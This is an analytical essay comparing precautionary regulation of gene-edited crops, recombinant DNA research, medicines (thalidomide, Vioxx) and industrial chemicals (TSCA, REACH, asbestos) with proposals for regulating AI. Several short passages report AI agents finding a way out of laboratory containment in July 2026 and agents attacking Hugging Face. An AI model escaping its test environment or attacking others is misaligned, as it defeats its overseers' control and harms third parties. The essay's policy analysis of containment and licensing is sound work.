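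Detlef Weigel, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Biology in Germany, told Último Segundo that there is no convincing scientific reason to treat an edited plant without foreign DNA like a classic genetically modified one. iDNES.cz reports that the European Food Safety Authority has found no greater risk in NGT-1 plants than in conventional ones. Some scientists disagree, and organic farmers' groups object that companies could use patents to control seeds. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, the new rules require sellers to label NGT-1 seed and bar organic farmers from using it. Food made from NGT-1 plants needs no such label.

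The patent dispute helps explain why safety evidence did not loosen the EU's rules sooner. Feeding studies cannot settle who should own seeds or whether shoppers have a right to know how breeders made their food. Concerns about ownership and disclosure may justify patent limits or labels, but they are poor reasons to require a safety assessment. When one approval procedure has to deal with these concerns as well as safety, evidence on any one of them is unlikely to change the outcome. The reform is also limited to plants, and gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no comparable route to approval (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*).

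### Loosening precautions on AI

A compute threshold resembles the EU's process trigger. Both depend on how something was made, and both can apply before anyone has tested the result. A capability test, or an audit of how an employer uses hiring software, is closer to a product trigger. Compute is the better process trigger because more of it tends to make a model more capable, whereas the insertion of a gene is a poor guide to a crop's danger. A developer that crosses the EU's compute threshold can still sell its model, but a seed company needs permission before selling a modified crop.

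Laboratory tests may not be able to distinguish an edited plant with no foreign DNA from a natural mutant, so regulators rely on honest declarations from developers, as AI regulators do for training compute.

The NIH could relax its guidelines quickly because most research continued under containment and kept producing evidence, the agency funded experiments on the specific dangers people feared, and it could change the guidelines without Congress. These conditions were weaker for the EU's crop rules. Hardly any of the crops were grown in Europe, and any real change to the law needed the agreement of the European Parliament and a large majority of member governments. AI rules could follow either example. The Commission can change its compute threshold without a new act of Parliament, though it has not yet done so.

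AI developers have stronger reasons to resist a pause than the scientists at Asilomar did. Those scientists were rivals too, but they competed mostly for discoveries. Fredrickson describes Watson threatening to force a young researcher, Andrew Lewis, to share his virus samples. A single public agency, the NIH, paid for much of their work, and commercial interests were only beginning to matter, although Stanford had applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974. AI companies compete for customers and investors and pay for their own research. A voluntary agreement among them is therefore less likely to last, and no funder has the NIH's power over all of them.

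The K-12 bacteria of 1979 were essentially the same as those of 1975, so the NIH could treat four years of safe work as good evidence about the fifth. A year of safe use of one AI model is much weaker evidence about its successor, which may have abilities that the first one lacked. Evidence from existing models could justify relaxing duties for those models and others of similar ability, but it would be a mistake to relax the stricter rules for the most capable new models on the same evidence.

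Containment also differs because AI agents, unlike weakened bacteria, can look for a way out of the laboratory, and OpenAI's agents found one in July 2026. The Asilomar requirement to test a barrier before relying on it would have been useful in that case, but a test environment that held one model may not hold the next. Evidence that would justify weaker containment is therefore harder to get for AI, because testers have to repeat the work with each more capable model.

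AI companies' own rules are, if anything, too easy to loosen. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its pledge to pause, whereas the NIH relaxed its guidelines because of evidence about the hazard. The NIH's committee also met in public, published its records and eventually included people from outside the profession. Similar arrangements at an AI company would not prevent bad decisions, but they would let outsiders check whether its reason for relaxing a safeguard was related to the risk.

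## Medicines before and after approval

The NIH and the EU restricted genetic engineering first and gathered most of the evidence about its risks later. By contrast, a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first test it on people and show the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA keeps collecting reports of harm after the drug is on sale. The ban on selling untested drugs is a precaution that makes companies produce evidence. Testing still delays drugs that would have helped people, and some drugs that pass turn out to be dangerous.

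### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for throat infections, after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, recounts that the liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But a company could start selling if the FDA didn't reject its application by a deadline, normally 60 days.

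Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Women in 46 countries took it, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe deformities. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept it off the American market because she thought the company had not tested it adequately. The 1938 law worked in this case, but it depended on an unusually determined official to enforce it.

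But that law barely covered experiments. The political scientist David Seidman reports in his 1977 essay *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that 1,200 American doctors received over 2.5 million "experimental" thalidomide tablets. About 20,000 patients took the drug, including 624 who were reported as pregnant, and ten babies were born deformed. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

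The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962 gave the FDA control over these experiments. Companies had to submit their plans before testing a drug on people, and the rules generally required the subjects' consent. Companies also had to show in well-controlled studies that the drug worked, and they could no longer start selling it just because the FDA had missed a deadline.

The requirement to prove efficacy came from hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding since 1959 on companies that charged high prices for drugs of doubtful value. It had little to do with thalidomide, although that scandal got his bill through Congress. The FDA then had experts review the drugs already on sale. By 1984 it had dealt with 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, or 31%, ineffective.

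### What clinical trials can detect

Companies usually test a drug on people in three phases before approval. For each phase, the last column of the table shows roughly how rare a side effect can be and still have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in the trial. The figures are based on 100, 300 and 3,000 people taking the drug in the three phases.

| Phase | Typical number of people | Main question | Rarest side effect likely to appear |
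|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | What dose can people tolerate? | 1 in 33 |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work, and at what dose? | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work better than a placebo or another treatment? | 1 in 1,000 |

Suppose a side effect strikes 1 patient in 10,000 and 3,000 people take the drug in trials. The chance that the trials include even one case is

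1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 26%.

The company and the FDA would therefore see no cases of the side effect about three times out of four. If a million people took the drug after approval, around 100 of them would suffer it. Raising the chance of seeing a case to 95% would take a trial of about 30,000 people, ten times as many. Companies would probably abandon some useful drugs because of the cost.

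A single case may not be enough either. Doctors will notice a rare deformity, but a heart attack caused by a drug looks like any other in an elderly patient, so researchers need a comparison group to find the link. A larger trial also doesn't help if it leaves out the people at risk. A trial of thalidomide in men, however large, would not have revealed the harm it does to a fetus.

### What delay costs

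In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure what patients had lost because of the 1962 amendments. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities, or drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before, a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman built a statistical model of the years before the amendments, based mainly on the size of the drug market. It predicted about 41 new entities a year for the later period, so he attributed the whole decline to the amendments.

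Patients would have lost nothing from having fewer new drugs if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman checked whether companies had been fooling doctors before 1962. If they had, demand for new drugs should have fallen as doctors gained experience with them, but it hardly fell over four years. For 1970, he estimated that patients lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from missing drugs and another $50 million from weaker price competition. He put the savings from avoiding ineffective drugs at no more than $100–150 million, then cut that by more than half because buyers would eventually have stopped using many of them. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs.

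Economists who shared his concern about regulation criticised how he had measured the decline. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, point out that he attributed to the amendments whatever part of the decline his model could not explain. Researchers may have been running out of easy discoveries, for example, or thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more cautious regardless of the law. Better methods of detecting toxic effects also made testing more expensive, and companies might have adopted them without the amendments.

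Grabowski and his co-authors proposed Britain as a comparison because it did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. New drug introductions fell there too, which suggests that regulation was not the only cause. But many drugs sold in Britain came from American companies, so American rules could have reduced British introductions as well. Peltzman noted that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. The amendments probably reduced innovation considerably, though by less than Peltzman claimed.

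Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is weaker. He checked it against evaluations by the American Medical Association and found that 16 of 80 new chemical entities from 1960–62 were ineffective, unproven or no better value than an alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. He considered the money wasted on such drugs small in both periods. But new chemical entities were a minority of new products. Companies had also been introducing almost 300 others a year, mostly combinations of existing drugs, which Peltzman acknowledged the association viewed very critically. The FDA's finding that 31% of older products were ineffective suggests that he missed a large part of the benefit. The article also leaves out drug safety, which he treated separately.

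The pharmacologist William Wardell avoided some of these problems by comparing particular drugs. According to Seidman, Wardell found that Britain had gained more from getting useful drugs sooner than it had lost through additional side effects. In 1973 the FDA told a Senate committee that Americans were not missing any valuable drug known to be safe and effective. This claim was close to circular, since the FDA itself decided which drugs met that description, and the agency retracted it the following year. Critics had a list of drugs they said Americans were missing, which included practolol, a British heart medicine. Its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s because it had damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings.

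Officials have a personal reason to prefer delay. Alexander Schmidt, who headed the FDA in the 1970s, said that Congress had often held hearings to criticise the agency for approving a drug but, as far as the agency could find, never to investigate a failure to approve one. People injured by a drug can testify, but those whom an unavailable drug would have helped rarely know it. Seidman reports that the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one sceptical official could block them.

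Delay does the most harm in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later economic study, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

### The warnings about Vioxx

The FDA approved rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. As intended, it caused less stomach damage than older painkillers, but it also caused heart attacks and strokes. Merck did not withdraw it until more than five years after approval.

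| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1999 | The FDA approves Vioxx |
| June 2000 | The FDA receives the results of VIGOR, a trial by Merck that found more heart attacks among Vioxx users |
| February 2001 | The FDA prepares two reports on possible harm to the heart and circulation |
| April 2002 | Vioxx's label gains a warning about heart attacks and strokes |
| September 2004 | Another trial, APPROVe, confirms the danger and Merck withdraws Vioxx |

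*Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* describes VIGOR, a trial that compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 patients. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that heart attacks occurred in 0.5% of the Vioxx group and 0.1% of the naproxen group, or roughly 20 patients against four in groups of about 4,000. If the drugs had been equally safe, a gap this large would have appeared by chance less than once in 500 trials.

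The VIGOR researchers suggested that naproxen might protect the heart, as aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out. But naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to explain the whole gap, far more than trials have found for aspirin. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that scientists urged the FDA to ask for further safety trials, but the agency did not. The answer eventually came from APPROVe, a trial Merck was running to find out whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel.

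Merck and the FDA both had the main warning by June 2000, but the drug stayed on sale for another 51 of its roughly 64 months on the market. Outsiders had less evidence because Merck controlled much of it. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that the published article on another Merck trial left out some participants' deaths. That article's first author said that Merck had written the initial draft and that he had relied on the data it gave him.

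APPROVe found 16 additional heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients, so the harm was not especially rare, but the difference emerged only after 18 months of treatment. The earlier trials had also restricted how many people with heart disease could take part. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* found that 68.8% of older patients who received arthritis drugs in Western Australia in 2000 were also taking drugs for heart or circulatory disease. The earlier trials therefore provided little evidence about a large share of the people who would use the drug.

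Voluntary reports from doctors and patients were also a poor safeguard. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, a 2026 study, cites an estimate that voluntary reporting systems miss more than 90% of serious drug reactions. They are especially bad at detecting a rise in common conditions such as heart attacks.

Estimates of the total harm vary widely. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites research by Graham and co-authors suggesting that Vioxx caused up to 120,000 cardiovascular events in the United States, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal. The 2026 study gives a possible worldwide figure of 1.3 million, which follows from the number of users:

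80 million × 16 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 1.3 million.

This estimate assumes that every user faced the same additional risk as patients in a long trial. It is probably much too high, because many people take painkillers only briefly. However, users who already had heart disease may have faced a greater risk than the trial's participants.

### The FDA's powers since 2007

When the VIGOR results arrived, the FDA could refuse to approve a drug or try to remove it from the market, but it had little power in between. It generally had to negotiate with a company over new trials and changes to the label. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 let it:

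- order a company to carry out further studies or trials of an approved drug if there are signs of a serious risk and existing monitoring is not enough;
- order changes to the safety information on a label, under a short timetable;
- require a company to limit how a drug is distributed or used, for example to doctors with special training;
- fine companies that don't comply.

The act also required the FDA to build a system for searching the medical and insurance records of at least 100 million people, so that the agency would depend less on voluntary reports. The act required companies to post the results of many trials in a public database, which makes unfavourable findings harder to hide.

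Under this law the FDA could have ordered a trial of Vioxx against a placebo in 2000, but it would not have been required to. Officials would have had to decide that the trial was necessary, which they did not do at the time, and the results might still have taken years.

Controls on distribution can also keep a dangerous drug available to the patients who need it. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, with strict measures to prevent its use during pregnancy.

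### Licensing AI models

Some people want governments to license the most capable AI models in a similar way. *Certified Safe* names the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among supporters of the general idea, and sets out a detailed scheme based mainly on how the United States certifies aircraft. Before training a model above a large compute threshold, a developer would need authorisation, which would depend partly on its security measures. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on requirements and on experiments to test each one. The developer could release the model only if it passed, and only under the conditions the regulator set.

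The best feature of this scheme is that it starts before release. Americans took thalidomide in poorly supervised experiments, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI was using only for research. In both cases, requiring a licence to sell would have come too late. Even without licensing models, governments could require developers to submit plans for dangerous AI tests, as drug companies have done since 1962.

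*Certified Safe* supports its case with the safety record of American commercial aviation, which it says had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That count leaves out the 346 people killed when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019. American officials had certified the design after letting Boeing do much of the checking itself. An AI regulator would also be tempted to rely on developers' staff, who know the models best.

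Drug approval depends on a defined product that stays the same, a defined use and a measurable result. General-purpose AI models fall short on all of these to varying degrees.

A drug is a particular substance in a particular dose, but an AI model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and safeguards, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face attack. A regulator could license the model together with this setup, but the developer would then need permission for many routine changes. If the developer released the model openly, anybody could change the setup.

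An AI model's use is harder to define than a drug's. The FDA approves a drug for stated conditions, and although doctors may prescribe it for others, the company can't advertise those uses. Officials can therefore weigh a cancer drug's side effects against the disease it treats. Regulators have no comparable way to weigh a chatbot's help with millions of people's homework against a small chance that it helps somebody build a weapon.

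Testers also cannot safely measure catastrophic outcomes themselves, so they have to use substitutes such as written questions. The laboratory trial with novices produced much less alarming results than computer-based tests had. Substitutes have misled drug regulators too. In 1989 a trial showed that two drugs, approved because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, made heart attack survivors more likely to die.

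Running an AI model 30,000 times is far cheaper than recruiting 30,000 patients for a drug trial, so a developer could look for a one-in-10,000 failure before release. But the test would have to resemble real use closely enough that the model couldn't distinguish the two.

AI differs most from medicines on the last condition, a stable product. A tablet contains the same active ingredient for decades, while AI companies replace their leading models within months and alter them between releases. The final phase of a drug trial often takes one to four years, so a regulator that tested AI models at that pace would be approving models that had already been replaced.

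These problems are smaller when an AI product has a specific purpose. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Its main idea, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), is to assess such devices somewhat as medical schools and licensing bodies assess doctors. A device would first be tested on clinical knowledge, safety and communication. Its maker would then have to show that it worked under realistic conditions, sometimes with a full clinical trial. Even here the FDA worries that a device that accepts any question may be hard to confine to its intended use.

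The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Wardell recommended a similar approach for drugs in the 1970s. This approach could get useful products to patients sooner, and it suits software, which a company can correct or withdraw faster than a pill. But monitoring of Vioxx produced a strong warning, and the drug stayed on sale for another four years. Before the FDA accepts weaker evidence before sale, it should decide which findings will force a company to run new tests or stop selling. The state laws on AI incident reporting don't settle that question either, since they require developers to report certain failures but give officials no general power to order a new study.

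## Industrial chemicals and the duty to test

American law requires drug companies to test their products before selling them, but for decades it let manufacturers sell industrial chemicals without any testing. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to justify each test it wanted a company to run. In 2007 the European Union adopted the opposite rule, requiring companies to provide data on a chemical before they could sell it.

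### The circle in the 1976 law

TSCA covers solvents, ingredients of plastics and other substances that fall outside the laws on drugs, pesticides, food additives and cosmetics. About 62,000 such chemicals were already in use when EPA began its reviews in 1979. Companies could keep selling them, and the act set no deadline for EPA to examine them.

To order tests on one of these chemicals, EPA had to find that the existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to show either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and exposure was or might be substantial. The first route was circular, because EPA needed some evidence of danger before it could order tests to look for it. The second required no evidence of toxicity, but EPA needed information about production and exposure, much of which companies held.

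In *Chemical Regulation*, Stephenson (2006) described the results to the Senate on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. EPA officials said they might need one rule to obtain the data companies already had and a second to order new tests. Each rule could take two to ten years to finish. By 2006 EPA had ordered tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had banned or limited only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. Progress had been even slower at first. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991) found that in 15 years EPA had received test results for 22 chemicals and assessed 13 of them.

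These figures show only that EPA had little means of finding out whether the other chemicals were dangerous. In 1998 it turned to a voluntary programme, in which companies agreed to supply basic data on chemicals made or imported in amounts above a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) a year. The programme covered about 2,800 chemicals, but for more than 200 of them no company had agreed to provide the data.

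TSCA treated new chemicals differently from existing ones. A company had to notify EPA 90 days before starting production and submit any test results it already had, but it did not have to run new tests. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2007), EPA could restrict a new chemical if there was too little information to evaluate it and it might pose an unreasonable risk. EPA had taken some action on more than 3,600 of roughly 45,000 new chemicals, or 8%, compared with about 0.008% of existing chemicals. Some of those actions were probably mild, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Even so, EPA acted far more often where the law let it treat missing evidence as a reason for caution.

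Exempting the old chemicals also gave companies a reason to keep using them instead of developing new ones that might be safer. The EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI could similarly give companies a reason to keep using older hiring software.

### The asbestos ban

EPA's attempt to ban asbestos showed how much evidence the agency needed to restrict a chemical, even after the science was well established. The agency started work in 1979, and a panel reviewed more than 100 studies. In 1986 EPA concluded that asbestos posed an unreasonable risk, and in 1989 it issued a three-stage ban on most products containing asbestos.

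The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban in 1991. TSCA required "substantial evidence" for such a rule, and Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, wrote for the court that EPA had not provided it. One of his objections, a procedural one, was that EPA had not told the public until after the hearings that, for some products, it had based most of its estimate of the benefits on exposure to similar products.

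The court also held that EPA had not shown, as the act required, that a ban was the least burdensome way to deal with the risk. EPA would have had to assess milder measures first, such as labels or limits on particular uses. The court expected it to consider the dangers of substitutes too.

EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it gave less weight to lives saved in the future, at a cost of $450–800 million. That is roughly $2–5 million per life, but the cost varied widely between products. By EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would have cost at least $43 million per life saved. The court had a reasonable case against parts of the ban, but a much weaker one for leaving nearly all asbestos products on the market. After the ruling, spending a decade on any future ban looked like a poor use of time.

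The legal scholar Rothschild (2024) reports that EPA stopped trying to ban chemicals under TSCA after the ruling. According to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out*, the ban remained in place for any new use of asbestos and for a few existing products, including flooring felt and some kinds of paper. GAO noted in 2009 that the European Union and a number of other countries had largely banned asbestos.

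### The 2016 reform and the second asbestos rule

Since Congress amended TSCA in 2016, EPA can order tests without first showing that a chemical may be dangerous, and it no longer has to choose the least burdensome restriction. It must also review existing chemicals on a schedule. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) explains that EPA must make a formal decision on the risk of each new chemical before anyone manufactures it.

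The reform removed the circular legal requirement, but EPA did not have enough staff to keep up with its reviews. GAO found in 2023 that the agency had missed most of its deadlines for existing chemicals. It had also typically finished less than 10% of its new chemical reviews on time between 2017 and 2022. A duty to review thousands of products has little effect without enough staff to carry it out, as critics of the EU's AI Office have also argued.

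In March 2024 EPA banned several uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies were still known to import, 35 years after its first ban. Industry groups sued because they thought the rule was too strict, as did a union and public health groups that thought it was too weak. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Engelhardt, 2026). The court found that none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule injured them, so it could not consider whether the rule was lawful.

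The asbestos rule therefore remains in force, but its legal basis is untested. In September a different panel of the same court had struck down EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* reports that in 2020 EPA assessed 53 uses of the solvent separately and found an unreasonable risk in 47. In 2022 EPA replaced these findings with a single judgement on the chemical as a whole, which did not assume that workers would wear protective equipment. The court found that EPA's approach exceeded its powers and lacked substantial evidence. Disputes over whether to regulate AI models or their applications raise much the same question about what to assess.

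### Data as a condition of sale in Europe

The EU's regulation on the Registration, Evaluation and Authorisation of Chemicals (REACH) took effect in June 2007. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year generally has to register it and supply data on its properties. REACH also covers chemicals that were already on the market, although companies had up to 11 years to register them.

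The required data increase with the amount that each company makes or imports. The table gives the main additions at each level.

| Tonnes a year | What the company must add |
|---|---|
| 1 | Physical properties and basic tests, for example of skin irritation and harm to water fleas |
| 10 | Tests of repeated exposure over about a month, a first check for effects on reproduction, and a safety assessment |
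| 100 | Exposure studies of about three months, and tests for harm to unborn offspring and long-term harm to water life |
| 1,000 | Further studies of reproduction and long-term effects, sometimes including cancer |

Companies can sometimes skip a test if they justify doing so, and at the two higher levels they need approval before starting new animal tests.

REACH has stricter rules for substances of very high concern, such as those that probably cause serious disease. Once officials put such a substance on the authorisation list, companies need permission to use it. They must generally show that they can control the risk. Otherwise, they can get permission only if the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. According to GAO, REACH is based on the principle that companies are responsible for showing that their chemicals do no harm.

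### Why tonnage is only a rough guide

When companies make more of a chemical, more of it is likely to reach people, rivers and soil. Tonnage is also easy to count and hard to dispute. EPA officials wanted a similar trigger for testing in the United States, and GAO recommended one to Congress in 2005.

But exposure depends on how people use the chemical. Suppose a factory uses 2,000 tonnes of one chemical inside sealed equipment and 0.001% of it, or 20 kilograms, escapes. Another company sells five tonnes of a chemical in a spray, and half of it, or 2,500 kilograms, ends up in the air of people's homes. That is 125 times as much, yet the second chemical needs only the most basic tests. REACH partly corrects for this by requiring less data on substances that companies use up under strict control while making something else.

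Tonnage also does not measure how toxic a chemical is. Risk depends on both hazard and exposure. Tonnage is a proxy for exposure, whereas training compute is a proxy for a model's capability, which is part of the hazard. The closer counterpart to tonnage in AI is the number of users, which the California report on frontier AI policy suggested as an additional measure. A rule could use compute to determine which models need tests before release, and the number of users to determine how much further evidence the developer must produce as the model spreads.

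Companies can stay just below a step to avoid its requirements. Because REACH counts each company's tonnage separately, ten importers could each bring in 0.9 tonnes of a substance, nine tonnes in all, without registering it. But having four steps makes the increase in requirements at each one smaller than it would be with a single threshold.

### The quality of companies' data

Requiring companies to supply data did not ensure that the data were good. In 2015 Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment screened registrations for chemicals in the highest tonnage band and judged that 58% failed at least one of the requirements it examined. A common problem was that companies replaced a test with results for a similar chemical without properly justifying the comparison. A deficient registration leaves regulators without the evidence the company was supposed to provide, though it does not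 mean that the chemical is dangerous.

The European Chemicals Agency originally had to check only 5% of registrations in each tonnage band for compliance, and the EU later raised this minimum to 20%. When the agency finds a gap, it can demand the missing data, but the chemical usually stays on sale in the meantime. A company that submits weak data can therefore gain years of sales before it has to pay for better tests.

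Disclosure makes it easier for outsiders to catch such problems. REACH places tighter limits on what companies can keep secret than the original TSCA did. EPA officials told GAO that companies claimed some information as confidential in about 95% of notices for new chemicals, and that the agency lacked the resources to challenge many of these claims. California's confidential reports on AI incidents are similarly closed to outsiders.

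### Warnings that came too late

The best-known collection of cases in which governments acted too late is *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, which the European Environment Agency, an EU body, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. According to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, each case study in the first volume was meant to establish when the first credible scientific warning appeared and what officials did about it. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not complete its ban on asbestos until 1999.

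The collection shows that governments can ignore good evidence for decades. It cannot show how often early warnings turn out to be right, because the editors chose cases where the warnings had been right. Comparisons between AI companies and the tobacco industry have the same problem. The editors did invite industry representatives to submit examples of unnecessary precautions, but received none they considered suitable.

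### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume. They expanded on a 2007 study they had published with a third author, for which they searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

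| Hansen and Tickner's judgement | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| No regulator acted | 11 |
| The critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would create or increase another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four cases that really were false alarms were all American. In one, the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 because it wrongly expected a crop disease to cause heavy losses again. In another, the government required a cancer warning in 1977 on saccharin, a sweetener that gave rats bladder cancer through a process that does not appear to matter in people. In a third, regulators were slow to allow irradiated food after withdrawing permission for irradiated bacon in 1968.

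The fourth case, the swine flu vaccinations of 1976, did the most direct harm. A new strain had infected 12 soldiers at a base in New Jersey and killed one, and experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The programme vaccinated about 40 million people before officials stopped it because of reports of a rare nerve disease, and the pandemic never came. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an outbreak, but others thought distribution would then take too long.

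Hansen and Tickner regard most of these decisions as reasonable given what officials knew. That is fair, since precautions against an unlikely disaster usually turn out to have been unnecessary. But they also conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", which their evidence does not support.

### How far to trust the count

Four out of 88 is about 5%, but this is not the error rate of precautionary rules, because the cases are a list of complaints, most of them from a handful of books and articles critical of regulation. Some of those critics were careless, and 11 of the cases involved no regulation at all. Their bad examples do not show that good ones are rare, and the search would have missed any unnecessary rule that nobody wrote about.

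The result also depends heavily on the 32 undecided cases. Sixty-four cases remain after excluding the 24 in which no regulator acted, the risk was defined too narrowly, or one risk was traded for another. False alarms make up 4 of the 64 (6%) if all the undecided risks are real, and 36 (56%) if none is real and regulators acted on all of them.

Hansen and Tickner classified the cases themselves. They relied on reviews by international and national bodies where they could, published their categories and acknowledged that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that their criteria counted many highly uncertain risks as real. He said they treated, for example, deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and disputed statistical links as proven causes. If he is right, the method would find few false alarms even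 if there were many.

They classed genetically modified organisms as undecided despite the European Commission's reassuring 2010 review, which shows how much the standard matters. Some environmental questions were still open, but that will nearly always be true of a category this broad. Evidence that something is harmless is hard to get in any field, and a restriction can make it harder to get by keeping the product out of use.

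The definition of a false alarm also excludes rules that are too strict for a small but real danger, such as a rule that would cost a billion dollars to prevent one mild illness. The National Academies make a similar point about cancer risks, noting that a substance is rarely simply dangerous or safe. The study also sets aside the six of the 88 cases that involved a trade-off between risks, which was the core of Sunstein's objection to precaution.

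Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms may do less lasting damage because officials can correct them quickly, but two of their own examples were corrected slowly. The saccharin warning lasted until 2000, and the FDA took about 15 years after the bacon decision to start approving irradiated foods again. They also credit the four false alarms with encouraging innovation, such as new sweeteners and a national system for monitoring disease. But they could not count the products that companies gave up developing, or what researchers would have worked on otherwise.

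The harms a restriction avoids are just as hard to count. If it prevents a cancer, no one can identify the patient it saved, and the disease might not have appeared for decades. Researchers can make a better estimate by comparing countries that restricted the same product at different times, as Wardell did with medicines in Britain and the United States. But asbestos cancers often appear 30 or more years after exposure, so such a comparison comes far too late to help officials decide whether to restrict it.
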